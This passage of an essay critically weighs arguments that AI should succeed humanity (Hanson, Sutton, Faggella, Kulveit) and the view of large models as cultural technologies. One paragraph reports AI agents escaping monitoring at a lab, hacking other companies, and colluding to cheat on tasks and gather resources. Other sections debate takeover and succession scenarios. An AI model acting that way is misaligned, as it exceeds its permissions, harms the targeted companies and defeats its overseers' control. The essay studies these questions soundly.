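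A standard formula from biology shows why the difference matters. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping another creature when

rB > C

Here C is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, B is the number the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness, roughly the chance that the recipient carries a copy of the same gene through common descent. For a daughter, r is 1/2, so selection favors helping her if she gains more than twice what the helper loses. For an AI, r is zero, so no benefit to the AI, however large, can make up for the helper's lost offspring.

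Suppose a couple decide not to have children so that they can spend their lives building AIs, and they teach those AIs that this is a fine way to live. The couple don't pass on their genes, but their belief may spread widely if the AIs repeat it to other people. Natural selection doesn't determine which result the couple should prefer. *On Memetics* therefore treats hostility to AI as an expected result of competition between lineages, not as a mistake about who one's descendants are.

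Hanson would probably reply that people owe no special loyalty to DNA. He calls it a "temporary choice" for encoding behaviour that "wasn't going to last forever". Many people would agree in practice, since they use contraception and don't regret it. But if people owe no special loyalty to DNA, it is hard to see why they should owe it to culture. They then have two lines of descent, genetic and cultural, with conflicting interests, and must choose between them on other grounds.

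There are many human cultures, and a model trained mostly on English web pages inherits much more from some than from others. Someone whose language has few books could reasonably see that model as another people's descendant, and as a competitor for their own children's attention.

Even between genetic ancestors and descendants, selection doesn't simply favour indulgence. *Ancestor-Descendant Conflict* (Stucky and Gardner, 2024) describes how ancestors may evolve to manipulate their descendants through tradition, so that the descendants treat one another more generously than suits their own genetic interests. For example, a grandmother is equally related to two grandchildren who are cousins, so her genes benefit whenever one gives up something worth more to the other. The cousins' relatedness to each other is only 1/8, so by Hamilton's rule giving benefits the giver's genes only if the other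 cousin gains more than eight times what the giver loses. If a family rule that cousins must share makes one lose 1 and the other gain 3, the grandmother's genes benefit but the giver's do not.

This fits badly with Hanson's description of the demand for fully aligned AI as a demand for minds that are "totally eternally enslaved or mind-controlled". Total control may well be wrong, but an evolved ancestor who taught AIs to be considerate towards human children would be doing roughly what the grandmother does. Taking evolution as a guide gives people no reason to bring up AIs without rules.

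### Rivals or descendants?

Hanson's case for indulgence also assumes that AIs are not yet rivals, which his 2023 essay supports with an analogy. He imagines someone who wants to stop anyone from leaving Earth because space is so large that its inhabitants would eventually dominate Earth and might kill everyone there. Hanson thinks this is confused as long as nobody lives in space, because future space people will be our descendants as much as future Earth people will. He allows that "once both Earth and space people coexist" it might make sense to support one's own side. He also allows some hostility from people who expect their personal descendants to be less suited to space than other people's.

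That last exception covers nearly everyone in the AI case, because no child can grow up to be a computer program. In the space case it would cover only some families, since any healthy child might grow up to live on a space station. The exception would shrink if people could copy their minds into computers, which Hanson explored in *The Age of Em*, but nobody can do that yet.

In 2023 it was also easier to argue that the other side did not exist. Hanson wrote then that most AIs were "just tools that do particular tasks when so instructed". He thought they were at least decades from being able to replace people at most job tasks, and that developers monitored and tested AI agents closely. He has also predicted a change after which the world economy might double every few months, but in a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he expected it "sometime in the next few centuries".

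AI has advanced faster than that. AI agents were automating programming tasks of several hours by 2025, and Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work by August 2026. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, hosted by Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026, Ege Erdil, the more cautious of the two researchers, gave 2040 as a median date for full automation, while Daniel Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Machines have not replaced people at most jobs, so Hanson's "decades" could still prove right. But Erdil's date is only 17 years after Hanson wrote, and it is for full automation, which is harder to reach than automating most job tasks.

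Close monitoring has also failed in some important cases. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recount how AI agents began to break loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, got onto the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. Groups of agents worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. Yudkowsky, the leading "doomer" whom Hanson's essay criticised by name, and his co-authors expect superhuman AI to kill everyone, so they may well have chosen the most alarming details. But an agent that breaks into a company's computers is competing with that company for them, even if humans taught it to program.

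The summer's events don't seem to have changed Hanson's mind, since he published "Don't Other AIs" on 25 September. He can also say that his argument is about AIs that nobody has built yet. When a reader compared AIs to the colonists who came to America, Hanson answered that AIs are not living on another continent and will not exist until people make and teach them.

That reply makes too much depend on the date. A model that a company plans in June would be a descendant to indulge, and the same model running in December would be a possible rival, even though its character had not changed. People can also foresee a conflict before the other side exists. If it will make sense to defend Earth from an armed colony, it makes sense to agree on some rules before the first ship leaves. A descendant can also be a rival, as when three sons of Henry II of England went to war against him in 1173.

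*Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* (James Hughes, 2026) compares AIs to immigrants and proposes a strict "immigration policy" for machine minds. Hughes has long defended human enhancement against the bioethicist Nick Agar, who warned that radically enhanced people would become an alien ruling class. Hughes now thinks Agar's warning applies to AI, because people who cannot understand a power would be ruled by it even if it were kind. A country can decide whom to admit before anyone arrives, so this comparison avoids the problem with dates. But Hanson is right that AIs inherit our culture, and the comparison leaves this out. Unlike immigrants, who bring a culture from somewhere else, AIs learn theirs mostly from the people deciding whether to admit them.

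Hanson has a better argument, which doesn't depend on calling AIs our descendants. He asks people who fear AI what they expected from their human descendants, and whether they ever thought they could control those people's values. Human values have changed enormously over the centuries and will probably keep changing. If we would accept great-great-grandchildren with alien values, rejecting AIs for theirs looks like prejudice. Hanson also worries about changing values. In Faggella's interview with him, *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, he warns that humanity is losing its capacity to adapt and that a more adaptive successor may replace the present world order.

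The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, takes the charge of prejudice seriously but thinks Hanson reaches his conclusion too quickly. Training an AI to fit into the human economy doesn't guarantee that it will have values like ours. Carlsmith also doubts that laws and social pressure would still protect people if AIs held most of the hard power. Human descendants with strange values would at least need food, air and one another, and most would care about their parents. Patel notes that the AIs of 2026 seem fairly nice on the whole, but Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed about how much that reveals about future AIs that will far outnumber and outthink us.

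## Does the course of evolution give a reason to welcome AI successors?

Hanson wants people to indulge AIs out of family feeling, because AIs will inherit human culture. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, thinks that AI is the next stage in the development of the universe and that people should be proud to bring it about. Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and he won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. He also argues that AI will succeed us whether or not anyone is proud of it. If that is true, people have reason to prepare for it, but showing that they should be glad takes a separate argument.

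### Is succession inevitable?

In September 2025, in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton gave his forecast in four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view about how the world should run.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around inevitably gain resources and power.

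Sutton concluded that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable". Patel agreed with this conclusion and with all four steps leading to it. In a starker earlier statement, quoted in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, Sutton said that the machines may "displace us from existence" and that we should not resist.

Restraining a technology without a world government is difficult but not impossible, and countries have sometimes done it. Every member of the United Nations ratified the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and together they phased out nearly all the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. That was easier than restraining AI would be, because industry soon had substitutes and no army needed the chemicals. AI could bring both wealth and military power, so countries would have much stronger reasons to cheat. But only a handful of companies can make the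 most advanced chips, so an agreement to hold AI back would not need the consent of all humanity.

The forecast does not need the step about understanding intelligence, because superintelligence may well arrive before anyone understands intelligence. AI developers have made their progress by training huge networks, and they can explain only fragments of what happens inside them.

There is good evidence that technical limits won't stop AI progress at the human level. AlphaGo beat the best human Go players after studying human games, and its successor AlphaZero beat AlphaGo without studying any. In September 2026, 10,000 agents settled a question about the Navier–Stokes equations that mathematicians had not managed to settle. People could still decide to stop AI development, but whether they will depends on whether they can coordinate.

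The claim about power is the most doubtful of the four. Sutton likes John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals". Something very good at achieving goals will tend to acquire resources, because they help with almost any goal. But achieving goals takes more than computation. The cleverest people in a country seldom run it, and the explorers in Muthukrishna and Henrich's examples died among people who were no cleverer but had better local knowledge. If human power comes largely from shared learning, a single brilliant AI might gain less power than Sutton expects, while a large population of AIs that share what they learn might gain more.

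Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports a 2023 exchange on this point. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, told Sutton that there were "virtually zero instances" on record of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. This is wrong about species, since people hunted the moa, New Zealand's giant flightless birds, to extinction within a couple of centuries of settling there. He also objected, more convincingly, to treating intelligence as a ranking of who dominates whom. Sutton replied that he too wanted to avoid dominance.

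Sutton's conclusion also covers "augmented humans", so a world run by our great-grandchildren with computer chips in their brains would make it true. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, points out that many people in Silicon Valley who want posthumans to replace our species reject AI successionism, because they want the posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves. The essay *Why I am not a successionist* illustrates the difference by comparing our evolution from chimp-like apes with an imagined case in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. Even if one of these two kinds of succession must happen, it doesn't follow that it must be the second.

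Sutton calls his four steps "clear and sure to happen". Someone slightly less sure might give each step a 90% chance if the ones before it hold. The chance that all four hold would then be 0.9⁴, or about 66%, which is a striking forecast but far from certain.

Sutton could answer that he said "over time", and that small risks add up. If each year brings a 2% chance that somebody builds an AI that takes over, the chance that it happens within a century is about 87%, and it approaches certainty over longer periods. But this assumes the yearly chance doesn't fall. If it halves every twenty years as countries get better at preventing a takeover, the total never reaches 45%, however long one waits. So a takeover is "inevitable" only if humanity remains as disorganised as it is now for as long as the researchers need, and Sutton's remark that no consensus exists today doesn't show that it will.

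People who believe something is inevitable can help make it so. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes a developer at a big AI company who expects a benevolent AI to rule people permanently. He called this "not my preferred outcome", but said superintelligence was something "we cannot stop at this point". His resignation alone would hardly matter, but if most of his colleagues agree with him, their shared belief is one reason nobody stops. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, criticises inevitability as a story that technology "prophets" promote while presenting themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe. The developer's remark also shows that someone can accept roughly what Sutton predicts and wish it were false.

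### From dust to designed minds

Sutton first argues for welcoming AI successors from a human point of view. People have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, so he would regard success as a triumph for science and the humanities. He then asks his listeners to take "the point of view of the universe". Dust gathered into stars, the stars made planets, and planets can give rise to life. Life is now producing designed things that can themselves design. Sutton counts this among the "four great stages of the universe" and thinks we should be proud of our part in it.

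Sutton restates this view in his abstract for *The future of AI*, a talk at a mathematics institute in Los Angeles. He writes that people can regard AI as a major stage that the universe was bound to reach, "in which case it should be embraced". In the same abstract, he opposes centralised control based on fear and favours decentralised cooperation, among AIs as well as among people.

Sutton uses "design" to mean making something whose workings the maker understands. Animals and plants are replicators, which can make more of themselves without such understanding. Parents, for example, produce intelligent children without knowing how their intelligence works. Sutton expects AIs to design other AIs, and says that in future they "may not be replicated at all".

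This puts Sutton at odds with Blackmore, for whom machines matter because they become a new kind of copier. It also means that Sutton is predicting more than further cultural evolution on better hardware, since an engineer who fully understood intelligence could design a better mind on paper, without copying an old one or trying out many new ones.

Designers copy a great deal. Architects, for example, learn from existing buildings. An AI that designed its successor would presumably also pass on what it knew about designing, which would be cultural transmission. The models of 2026 fit Sutton's description of replicated things better than that of designed ones, since companies can copy them perfectly and don't really understand how they work. He could easily accept this, because he considers large language models a dead end. But if he does, the progress of these models is weak evidence that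 the age of design has begun.

Sutton's successors would also owe less to human culture than present models do, because he expects them to learn from their own experience and not from human data. Patel raised Joseph Henrich's argument that nobody can work out alone how to hunt and prepare seals in the Arctic, so people have to begin by imitating their elders. Sutton agreed, but called this "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning". On his view, human culture might lead to the successor, but the successor would be an independent line that might carry little of it forward.

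Sutton expects AIs to learn from one another. For example, an AI with spare computing power might send a copy of itself to study Indonesia and then absorb what the copy had learned. He warns that the new knowledge could contain viruses or hidden goals, and that "you can lose your mind this way". Even in an age of design, minds that take in ideas from elsewhere would apparently face this problem.

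### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, who founded the AI research firm Emerj, agrees with Sutton that intelligence should advance beyond humans but is more selective about what should succeed us. His written definition, quoted in Sutner's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, describes a worthy successor as more capable and more intelligent than all of humanity, better at surviving, and "(subsequently)" of more moral value.

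In Koetsier's interview *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, Faggella sorts opinions on a grid. One axis is the future people hope for. Under "preservation", nobody ever builds anything close to exceeding humanity. "Progression" allows strong AI and brain enhancement but keeps humanity at the centre, and "ascension" lets intelligence go as far beyond us as we are beyond our remotest ancestors. The other axis is how to get there, ranging from strict control through international collaboration to no regulation. Faggella places himself at collaborative ascension, though he thinks it might make sense to stay with progression for a while. He doesn't believe a worthy successor will come automatically, and he wants enough coordination to avoid an arms race.

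He wants ascension because he extrapolates from the course of evolution. Humanity "bubbled up" from fish with legs, and before that from something like wriggling amino acids. Our lives are richer than theirs, and presumably life could become richer than ours by as much again. He calls the blooming of that richness "the great moral good".

Faggella took the idea to an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Sigal Samuel reports in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) that the audience included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told them he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella called him brave and said this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

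Faggella compared consciousness to a flame that humanity is carrying for now, and that may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. If AI could carry it much further, and have experiences of bliss and forms of moral value beyond our imagination, he asked, shouldn't we let it?

People could create AI successors and continue to exist alongside them, so it isn't obvious why they would have to yield. Part of the answer is that Faggella doubts they will have a choice. He said on Sutner's podcast that humanity would most likely "fade out" not long after AI reached the human level, and that people might at best arrange "a nice way of bowing out". Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, attributes to him the stronger view that people are morally obliged to create a species better than their own and then make way for it. Shapiro once held such a view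 and now rejects it.

The definition also infers moral value from ability without enough support. Cockroaches survive very well, and a large company can do far more than any of its employees, but few people think that either matters more than a child. Faggella's "subsequently" suggests that greater moral value follows from greater capability, intelligence and staying power, but it would follow only if these brought something else with them, such as richer experience.

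After the talk, Samuel sat beside a researcher from a major AI company who didn't mind if no humans survived. The researcher said that AIs learn from human text, so the human spirit would in some sense live on. He was comfortable with AI becoming humanity's heir because he saw it as a carrier of human culture. But scholars can still read thousands of Sumerian clay tablets, and nobody would say that this made it all right to kill the Sumerians. And if Sutton is right that future AIs will learn from experience instead of human text, they may not carry on human culture at all.

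### What premise is missing?

David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morals move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. The biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, made a related argument about evolution in his 1893 lecture "Evolution and Ethics". He argued that "fittest" means only best suited to the conditions, so if the northern hemisphere cooled enough, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae. Huxley thought that society makes moral progress by combating the "cosmic process" of evolution rather than imitating it.

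The philosopher G. E. Moore, in *Principia Ethica* (1903), criticised Herbert Spencer for writing as if "more evolved" meant "better". Someone who knows that a form of life is more evolved can still sensibly ask whether it is good. Philosophers dispute how much this proves, since people could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it is. Moore's question still means that anyone who says an outcome is good because a process was heading towards it has to supply a premise connecting the process's direction to what is good.

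Sutton's sentence about the universe has this gap at the words "in which case". The most direct way to close it would be to say that whatever the universe develops towards is good, which few people could accept for long. The physics that made the stars form will eventually make them burn out, and nearly all the dust in the universe never became part of anything alive. To get from dust to designed minds, Sutton has to pick out one sequence of events in cosmic history that he already admires.

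Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the effective accelerationist movement under the name Beff Jezos, has tried to find a direction for evolution in thermodynamics. In a passage quoted in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025), he writes that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy, and that his movement should help this along. Even if he is right about the physics, producing more entropy doesn't make a future better, since a forest fire turns free energy into entropy much faster than a forest does. There would also be little need for a movement to promote an outcome that physics already favours so strongly.

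Elon Musk wrote in October 2026 that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" (reproduced in Torres 2026, *Would the Singularity Foment War?*). A bootloader is a small program that starts up a computer's main software. Programmers write it for that purpose, but humans evolved without a purpose they could succeed or fail at.

Sutton defines intelligence in terms of achieving goals, whatever they are. More intelligence can therefore make things worse, as it would in a torturer. That would be a problem for Sutton if he argued instead that more intelligence is better.

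Faggella has more to work with, because he cares about experience. His argument becomes valid if it runs like this:

1. People ought to bring about as much valuable experience as they can, whoever has it.
2. Some possible AI would have far more valuable experience than humanity.
3. It can have that experience only if humanity yields.
4. Therefore people ought to yield to such an AI.

The argument no longer depends on evolution. Whether an AI would have any experiences is also a hard question. Faggella's interview *Martin Rees*, with the cosmologist and former president of the Royal Society, takes its subtitle from a similar conditional view, that if the AIs are conscious "we should step aside".

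It is also unclear why humanity would have to give way. Faggella imagines a posthuman intelligence that populates galaxies. Such a being would hardly need Earth, and it would lose almost nothing by leaving people one planet out of billions.

The premise about maximising experience has its own well-known difficulty. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a creature that always gets more enjoyment from things than other people lose by giving them up. Anyone who wants only to maximise enjoyment would have to sacrifice everyone to it. Some philosophers accept this, but most take it as a sign that people have claims that a larger total can't override. When Henry Sidgwick wrote of "the point of view of the Universe", more than a century before Sutton, he meant that one individual's good matters no more than another's, so people count from that point of view too.

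Samuel's reply in Vox is that value is always value to someone, and "we're valuable to us". That is a good answer to the idea that the universe itself prefers AI, but it doesn't settle a conflict with conscious AIs, who would be valuable to themselves. In Koetsier's interview, Faggella attributes a stricter view to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, that no posthuman experience would count, however wonderful, because it wouldn't be human. That looks arbitrary if the AI can suffer. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) argue that humans have absolute value because they are sentient, conscious and rational, and would consider a successor only if humans were threatened with extinction. But an AI with those qualities would seem to have the same value.

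A comment on *Alignment and succession* argues that anyone who states what makes things valuable has to admit that something other than humanity might have more of it. This is true of standards that only add up amounts, but not of a standard that also gives existing people a right not to be replaced, however much better the replacement might be. Such a standard can still allow exceptions. *Why I am not a successionist* accepts building a worthy successor if human extinction is nearly inevitable anyway, but rejects choosing one merely because it would produce more "utils".

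A case for giving AI control can also start from openly stated values, without appealing to the cosmos. An essay from Forethought argues that AIs are likely to be more virtuous than people and better at making decisions. Readers can test those claims, unlike the claim that the universe has a direction.

### Which successors?

Any premise about value that one adds will be true of only some AIs. Patel accepted Sutton's forecast but pressed him on this point. Even if AIs count as a future generation of humanity, he said, Nazis were human too, and people would worry about handing power to the next generation if they learned it would be Nazis.

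Sutton answered that most people have little influence over who controls governments or atom bombs anyway. He also thinks the world is in a "pretty bad" state, which makes him open to change. Patel replied that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both change, and that a Russian fed up with the tsar in the 1900s would have been wise to ask what kind of change was being proposed.

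A lack of influence doesn't seem to help Sutton's case, since people can still judge an outcome they can't affect. Leading AI researchers also have more influence over this outcome than almost anybody. Sutton also warned against feeling entitled, as if humans should always have things their way because they were here first, and he called it "aggressive" to insist that the future evolve in one particular way. But building a machine that takes over the future also imposes a future on people who disagree, and does so much more than objecting to the machine does.

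Patel then compared AI to children. Parents shouldn't plan for their son to become president and their daughter to run Intel, he said, but they should give their children good values so that if they end up with power, they use it decently. Sutton asked whether any values exist that everyone can agree on. Patel didn't think so, but said that parents manage to teach their children to be honest and to refuse to do harm without settling what true morality is.

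This is a sensible answer, although parents are in a better position than AI developers. For many years, a child is weaker than its parents and its mistakes are small. A child is also usually born with some capacity for affection and shame. As Patel said earlier, AI may gain great power very fast, and nobody fully understands it.

Sutton accepted the point about teaching general principles and added that change should be voluntary, which he called "a very important point". It may matter more than he realised, because handing control to AI is extremely unpopular with the general public, according to *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026). If succession has to be voluntary, it must not happen when people refuse it, and a succession that will happen whatever they say is not voluntary.

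Sutton also makes a moral argument that does not depend on the stages of the universe. In the 2023 discussion that Rifat describes, Sutton said that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be wrong, and that some AIs, though not self-driving cars, might be more like citizens than tools. If such AIs have interests, that is a serious argument for giving them rights. But being citizens would not give them a right to replace the other citizens, since citizens have to live alongside one another.

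### Why the idea appeals to people who build AI

Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, uses the study of cultural evolution to explain why such views spread. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, he writes that ideas spread for many reasons, and one is that they relieve an uncomfortable conflict between other beliefs. AI developers face several such conflicts. Most of them know the arguments that AI could be catastrophic and are speeding it up, yet they think of themselves as good people. They may also grieve that machines will make their skills obsolete, dread extinction, and fear being on the wrong side of history. Like most people in rich countries, they grew up believing that technology makes life better.

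An idea will spread among AI builders if it makes them heroes, puts them on the right side of history and lets them expect a good future. Successionism does all of this by combining ideas that were already circulating. Kulveit lists contempt for humanity, the extension of the fight against prejudice to machines, the idea that AIs are our children, and stories about inevitable progress. People recombine these until a version catches on. AI models may now add to this spread, since some chatbot personas persuade users to believe in AI consciousness or a human-machine partnership.

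Kulveit expects the discomfort to be strongest close to the development of advanced AI. This fits an estimate by Teslo, cited by Williams, that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover, with even more support inside AI companies. But a handover needn't involve human extinction, so many of those people aren't successionists. People who already admire AI may also be more likely to take jobs in the industry. Researchers could separate the two explanations by surveying employees before they join and again a few years later. If Kulveit is right, their views should shift towards succession after they start work, and shift more among those who know the arguments about risk.

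Kulveit says he considers successionism false and dangerous, but his post mostly sets aside whether it is true. A commenter objected that it's bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. The commenter added that someone could write much the same post about the AI safety movement, since people who warn of catastrophe also get to be heroes with an important secret. Kulveit replied that he had some of the same concerns about how belief in doom spreads.

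Kulveit's account gives people a reason not to put much weight on the fact that many AI developers favour succession, since they might favour it even if it were a terrible idea. A motive to believe something is a reason to check it independently, but it doesn't make the belief false, so the account can't show that Faggella is wrong about the value of experience.

An appendix to the post does contain some direct arguments. In one, Kulveit accuses successionists of defending the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then acting as if they had shown that the forms likely to arise by default are good. This criticism applies to anyone who would welcome whatever AI comes next, but not to Faggella, who told Koetsier that the first thing that "smells like strong AI" would not automatically be worthy.

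## Why do some scholars call AI models tools of human culture?

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that large models are a new way for people to use what other people have written, drawn and recorded. Farrell is a political scientist, Gopnik a developmental psychologist, Shalizi a statistician and Evans a sociologist. They reject the idea that AI is a kind of being that could take over, which Sutton and Faggella both accept even though they disagree about which AI should succeed humanity. If Farrell and his colleagues are right, a large model is somewhat like a public library, which is not the kind of thing that could succeed humanity.

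### Part library, part market

A cultural technology changes how people store, find or pass on culture. Shalizi points out in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025) that every technology is cultural in a loose sense, because people teach one another how to make it. Writing, print and sound recording belong to a narrower class because they change how people teach one another. The steam engine changed culture enormously but isn't in that class. Scholars can therefore call a large model a cultural technology without claiming anything about how much it will matter.

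Libraries and search engines help people find what others have made without changing it. Large models can also rework it, for example by condensing a long-winded report or turning a plain argument into flowery metaphors. For this reason, Farrell and colleagues also compare them to social technologies such as markets, bureaucracies and elections, which summarize what millions of people know and want in a form simple enough to act on.

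Prices are the easiest example. In a 1945 essay, the economist Friedrich Hayek imagined that tin had become scarce, perhaps because a mine had closed or somebody had found a new use for it. A company that makes cans doesn't need to know which, because the higher price is reason enough to use less tin. The price is a lossy summary, meaning it leaves out most of the detail and nobody can recover that detail from it. A closed mine and a new use could lead to the same price.

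A summary can leave out important information. The price of petrol doesn't include climate damage unless a government adds it with a tax. Before the 2008 financial crisis, central banks watched a few key figures that looked stable and paid little attention to the housing market, where problems were growing.

A large model is lossy too, because it mostly keeps patterns from its training text instead of the text itself. It uses those patterns to produce new text that resembles the old.

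The four authors' case that large models aren't agents rests on a further claim about what agents do. People and other animals perceive a changing world and act on it, build new models of it, revise those models when they are wrong, and come up with new goals. Cultural technologies pass on the results. According to the article, large models have no conception of truth and falsity and only "sample and generate text and images", and making them bigger will not change this. The authors accept that some other artificial system could one day do what people do, since human brains already do it.

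### The people behind a cover letter

The article's main example is a person who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter. The letter politely names the position in its first sentence because thousands of earlier applicants did so. It sounds warm but not too familiar, partly because of millions of other letters and partly because paid workers rated the model's earlier attempts. Shalizi adds that people who wrote job-hunting handbooks also contributed. The user contributes too, by knowing what to ask for and which sentences to delete.

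Farrell and his co-authors conclude that the user is dealing with all these people through a machine. The connection is real, and researchers can use a method called influence functions to estimate how much a particular training document influenced an answer. But they need access to both the model and its training text, so the applicant can't find out whose letters helped, though the company may be able to.

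The relationship is thin, since the earlier applicants don't know about it, mostly never agreed to it and get nothing from it. Still, nearly everything useful in the letter came from people, which is why someone might find it odd to call the chatbot a rival to human culture.

### What next-word training keeps

A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next, given the words before it. (In practice it often works with parts of words.) Training adjusts the model to make this quantity as small as possible, on average, over the whole training text:

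−log p(next word | earlier words)

The quantity is zero if the model gave a probability of 1 to the word somebody actually wrote, and it grows as that probability falls. With natural logarithms, it is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and about 3 for a probability of 0.05.

Suppose 100 cover letters contain the phrase "My greatest asset is my". Office workers wrote 95 of them, and continued with "experience". Shepherds wrote the other five, and continued with "dog". If the model can't tell from the earlier words who is writing, it has to make the same prediction for everybody:

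| Probability of "experience" | Loss on an office worker's letter | Loss on a shepherd's letter | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.24 |

The average is lowest when the probabilities match the frequencies in the text, at 0.95 and 0.05. Even then, the model does nearly sixty times worse on a shepherd's letter than on an office worker's.

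The model could do better by learning that words like "lambing" earlier in a letter make "dog" more likely, which would at best reduce the average loss from 0.20 to zero. But if shepherds had written only five letters in 10,000, learning the same pattern would reduce the loss by just 0.004. A model can learn only a limited number of such patterns, so training favours the common ones. Shalizi describes this as smoothing, meaning that the model treats many different contexts as if they were alike. Smoothing allows the model to give a sensible answer to a request that nobody has made before, but it also causes the model to miss rare patterns like the one in shepherds' letters.

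Rare patterns can become even rarer when the model generates text. If the software always picks the most likely word, no letter will ever mention a dog. Often the software only sharpens the probabilities. Squaring and rescaling them, for example, reduces "dog" from 5% to about 0.3%. In terms of cultural evolution, such a system favors the majority disproportionately and so selects against rare variants. Gökce Sahin, who sees language models as tools that can support human learners, worries that they offer a narrow range of culture because their training text comes mainly from Western and English-language sources.

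Users can partly correct for this. Shalizi explains that a prompt makes the model sample from the text that would follow it. A user who mentions being a shepherd may therefore get the dog back, provided the model learned the connection. Farrell and colleagues also suggest building groups of models that represent different outlooks and having them debate. Whether large models make culture more uniform depends partly on choices like these.

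### What human ratings add

A model trained only to predict the next word continues text, so it might respond to a request for a cover letter with three more requests for cover letters. To make it helpful, companies pay people to rate its answers, then train it to produce the kind of answers that people rate highly. There are tens of thousands of these raters, according to the *Science* article.

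At this point the model no longer aims to match the text that people wrote. In the usual form of the method, which penalises the model for straying too far from its earlier behaviour, the best new probability of an answer is proportional to

old probability × e^(score/β)

where a larger β keeps the model closer to what it was. Suppose that it gave a blunt answer 80% of the time and a polite one 20% of the time, and that β is 1. If the polite answer scores two points higher, its weight rises by a factor of about 7.4, and it now appears about 65% of the time.

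So the finished model reflects both what people have written and what a much smaller group of raters liked. Shalizi mentions that some raters may be using chatbots themselves, in which case the user is connected to other people through an additional machine.

### Is it a category error?

Farrell and Shalizi restated the argument in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They say that people who expect large models to become agents with their own motives are making "a category error". Philosophers associate the idea of a category error with Gilbert Ryle, who imagined a visitor to Oxford seeing all the colleges and libraries and then asking where the university was. The visitor has misunderstood what sort of thing a university is by expecting it to be another building.

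Farrell and Shalizi describe large models as "coarse-grainings", simplified pictures of something too complicated to handle in full. They also deny that language models are optimisers, meaning systems that search for the best way to reach some goal. Software optimises a model's internal settings during training, but they say that this does not make the model itself an optimiser. They are right about the distinction, but it does not rule out training producing an optimiser, since natural selection has no goals and still produced animals that do.

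The phrase "category error" is also stronger than the argument behind it, because the *Science* article accepts that artificial agents are possible in principle. Evidence about large models' abilities is therefore relevant to whether people can build an agent out of one. That evidence would be irrelevant if large models were like maps, which no amount of extra detail can turn into cities. Shalizi does make a similar comparison when he likens the fear of runaway AI to having nightmares about card catalogues going feral.

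### Four readings and an invented book

Scholars who agree that large models are cultural technologies can still disagree about how the models affect culture. In *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, Farrell compares four readings of that claim. A student might ask a chatbot for books on medieval beekeeping and get a convincing title that doesn't exist.

Farrell calls his own group's reading "Gopnikism", and it treats the invented book as an error in transmission. Human culture contains useful knowledge because people have tried things out in the world, but a model that handles only text can't check whether the book exists. Gopnik and her colleagues therefore expect models to be much better at passing on discoveries than at making them, which experiments can test.

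Interactionists, who draw on Dan Sperber's work, would be more interested in why the student believes the chatbot. People are fairly good at noticing when others try to fool them. But a chatbot has no intention to deceive, and the title it invents is roughly the most likely one for such a book, so it may sound more plausible than the real titles do.

Structuralists such as Leif Weatherby argue that meaning comes largely from how words relate to one another, and much less from the world or anyone's intentions. On this view, the chatbot has produced a piece of culture even though no author meant anything by it. The fourth reading, from Murray Shanahan and two co-authors, is that the model is playing a role. It has learned many stock characters, and here it plays a knowledgeable librarian, who would come up with a title.

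Of the four, the role-play reading is the most compatible with seeing AI models as agents. Shanahan thinks that if people come to live among the characters these models play and treat them as conscious, society may need to discuss the characters' moral standing.

Farrell places Ted Underwood, who uses computers to study literature, close to the structuralists. In *A more interesting upside of AI*, Underwood complains that people hear "cultural technology" as a put-down, as if culture were something to settle for after failing to build real intelligence. He thinks language and culture account for most of the difference between what humans and bonobos have achieved. Writing began as an imitation of speech, and later made possible things that speech could not support, such as the index, the novel and the scientific paper.

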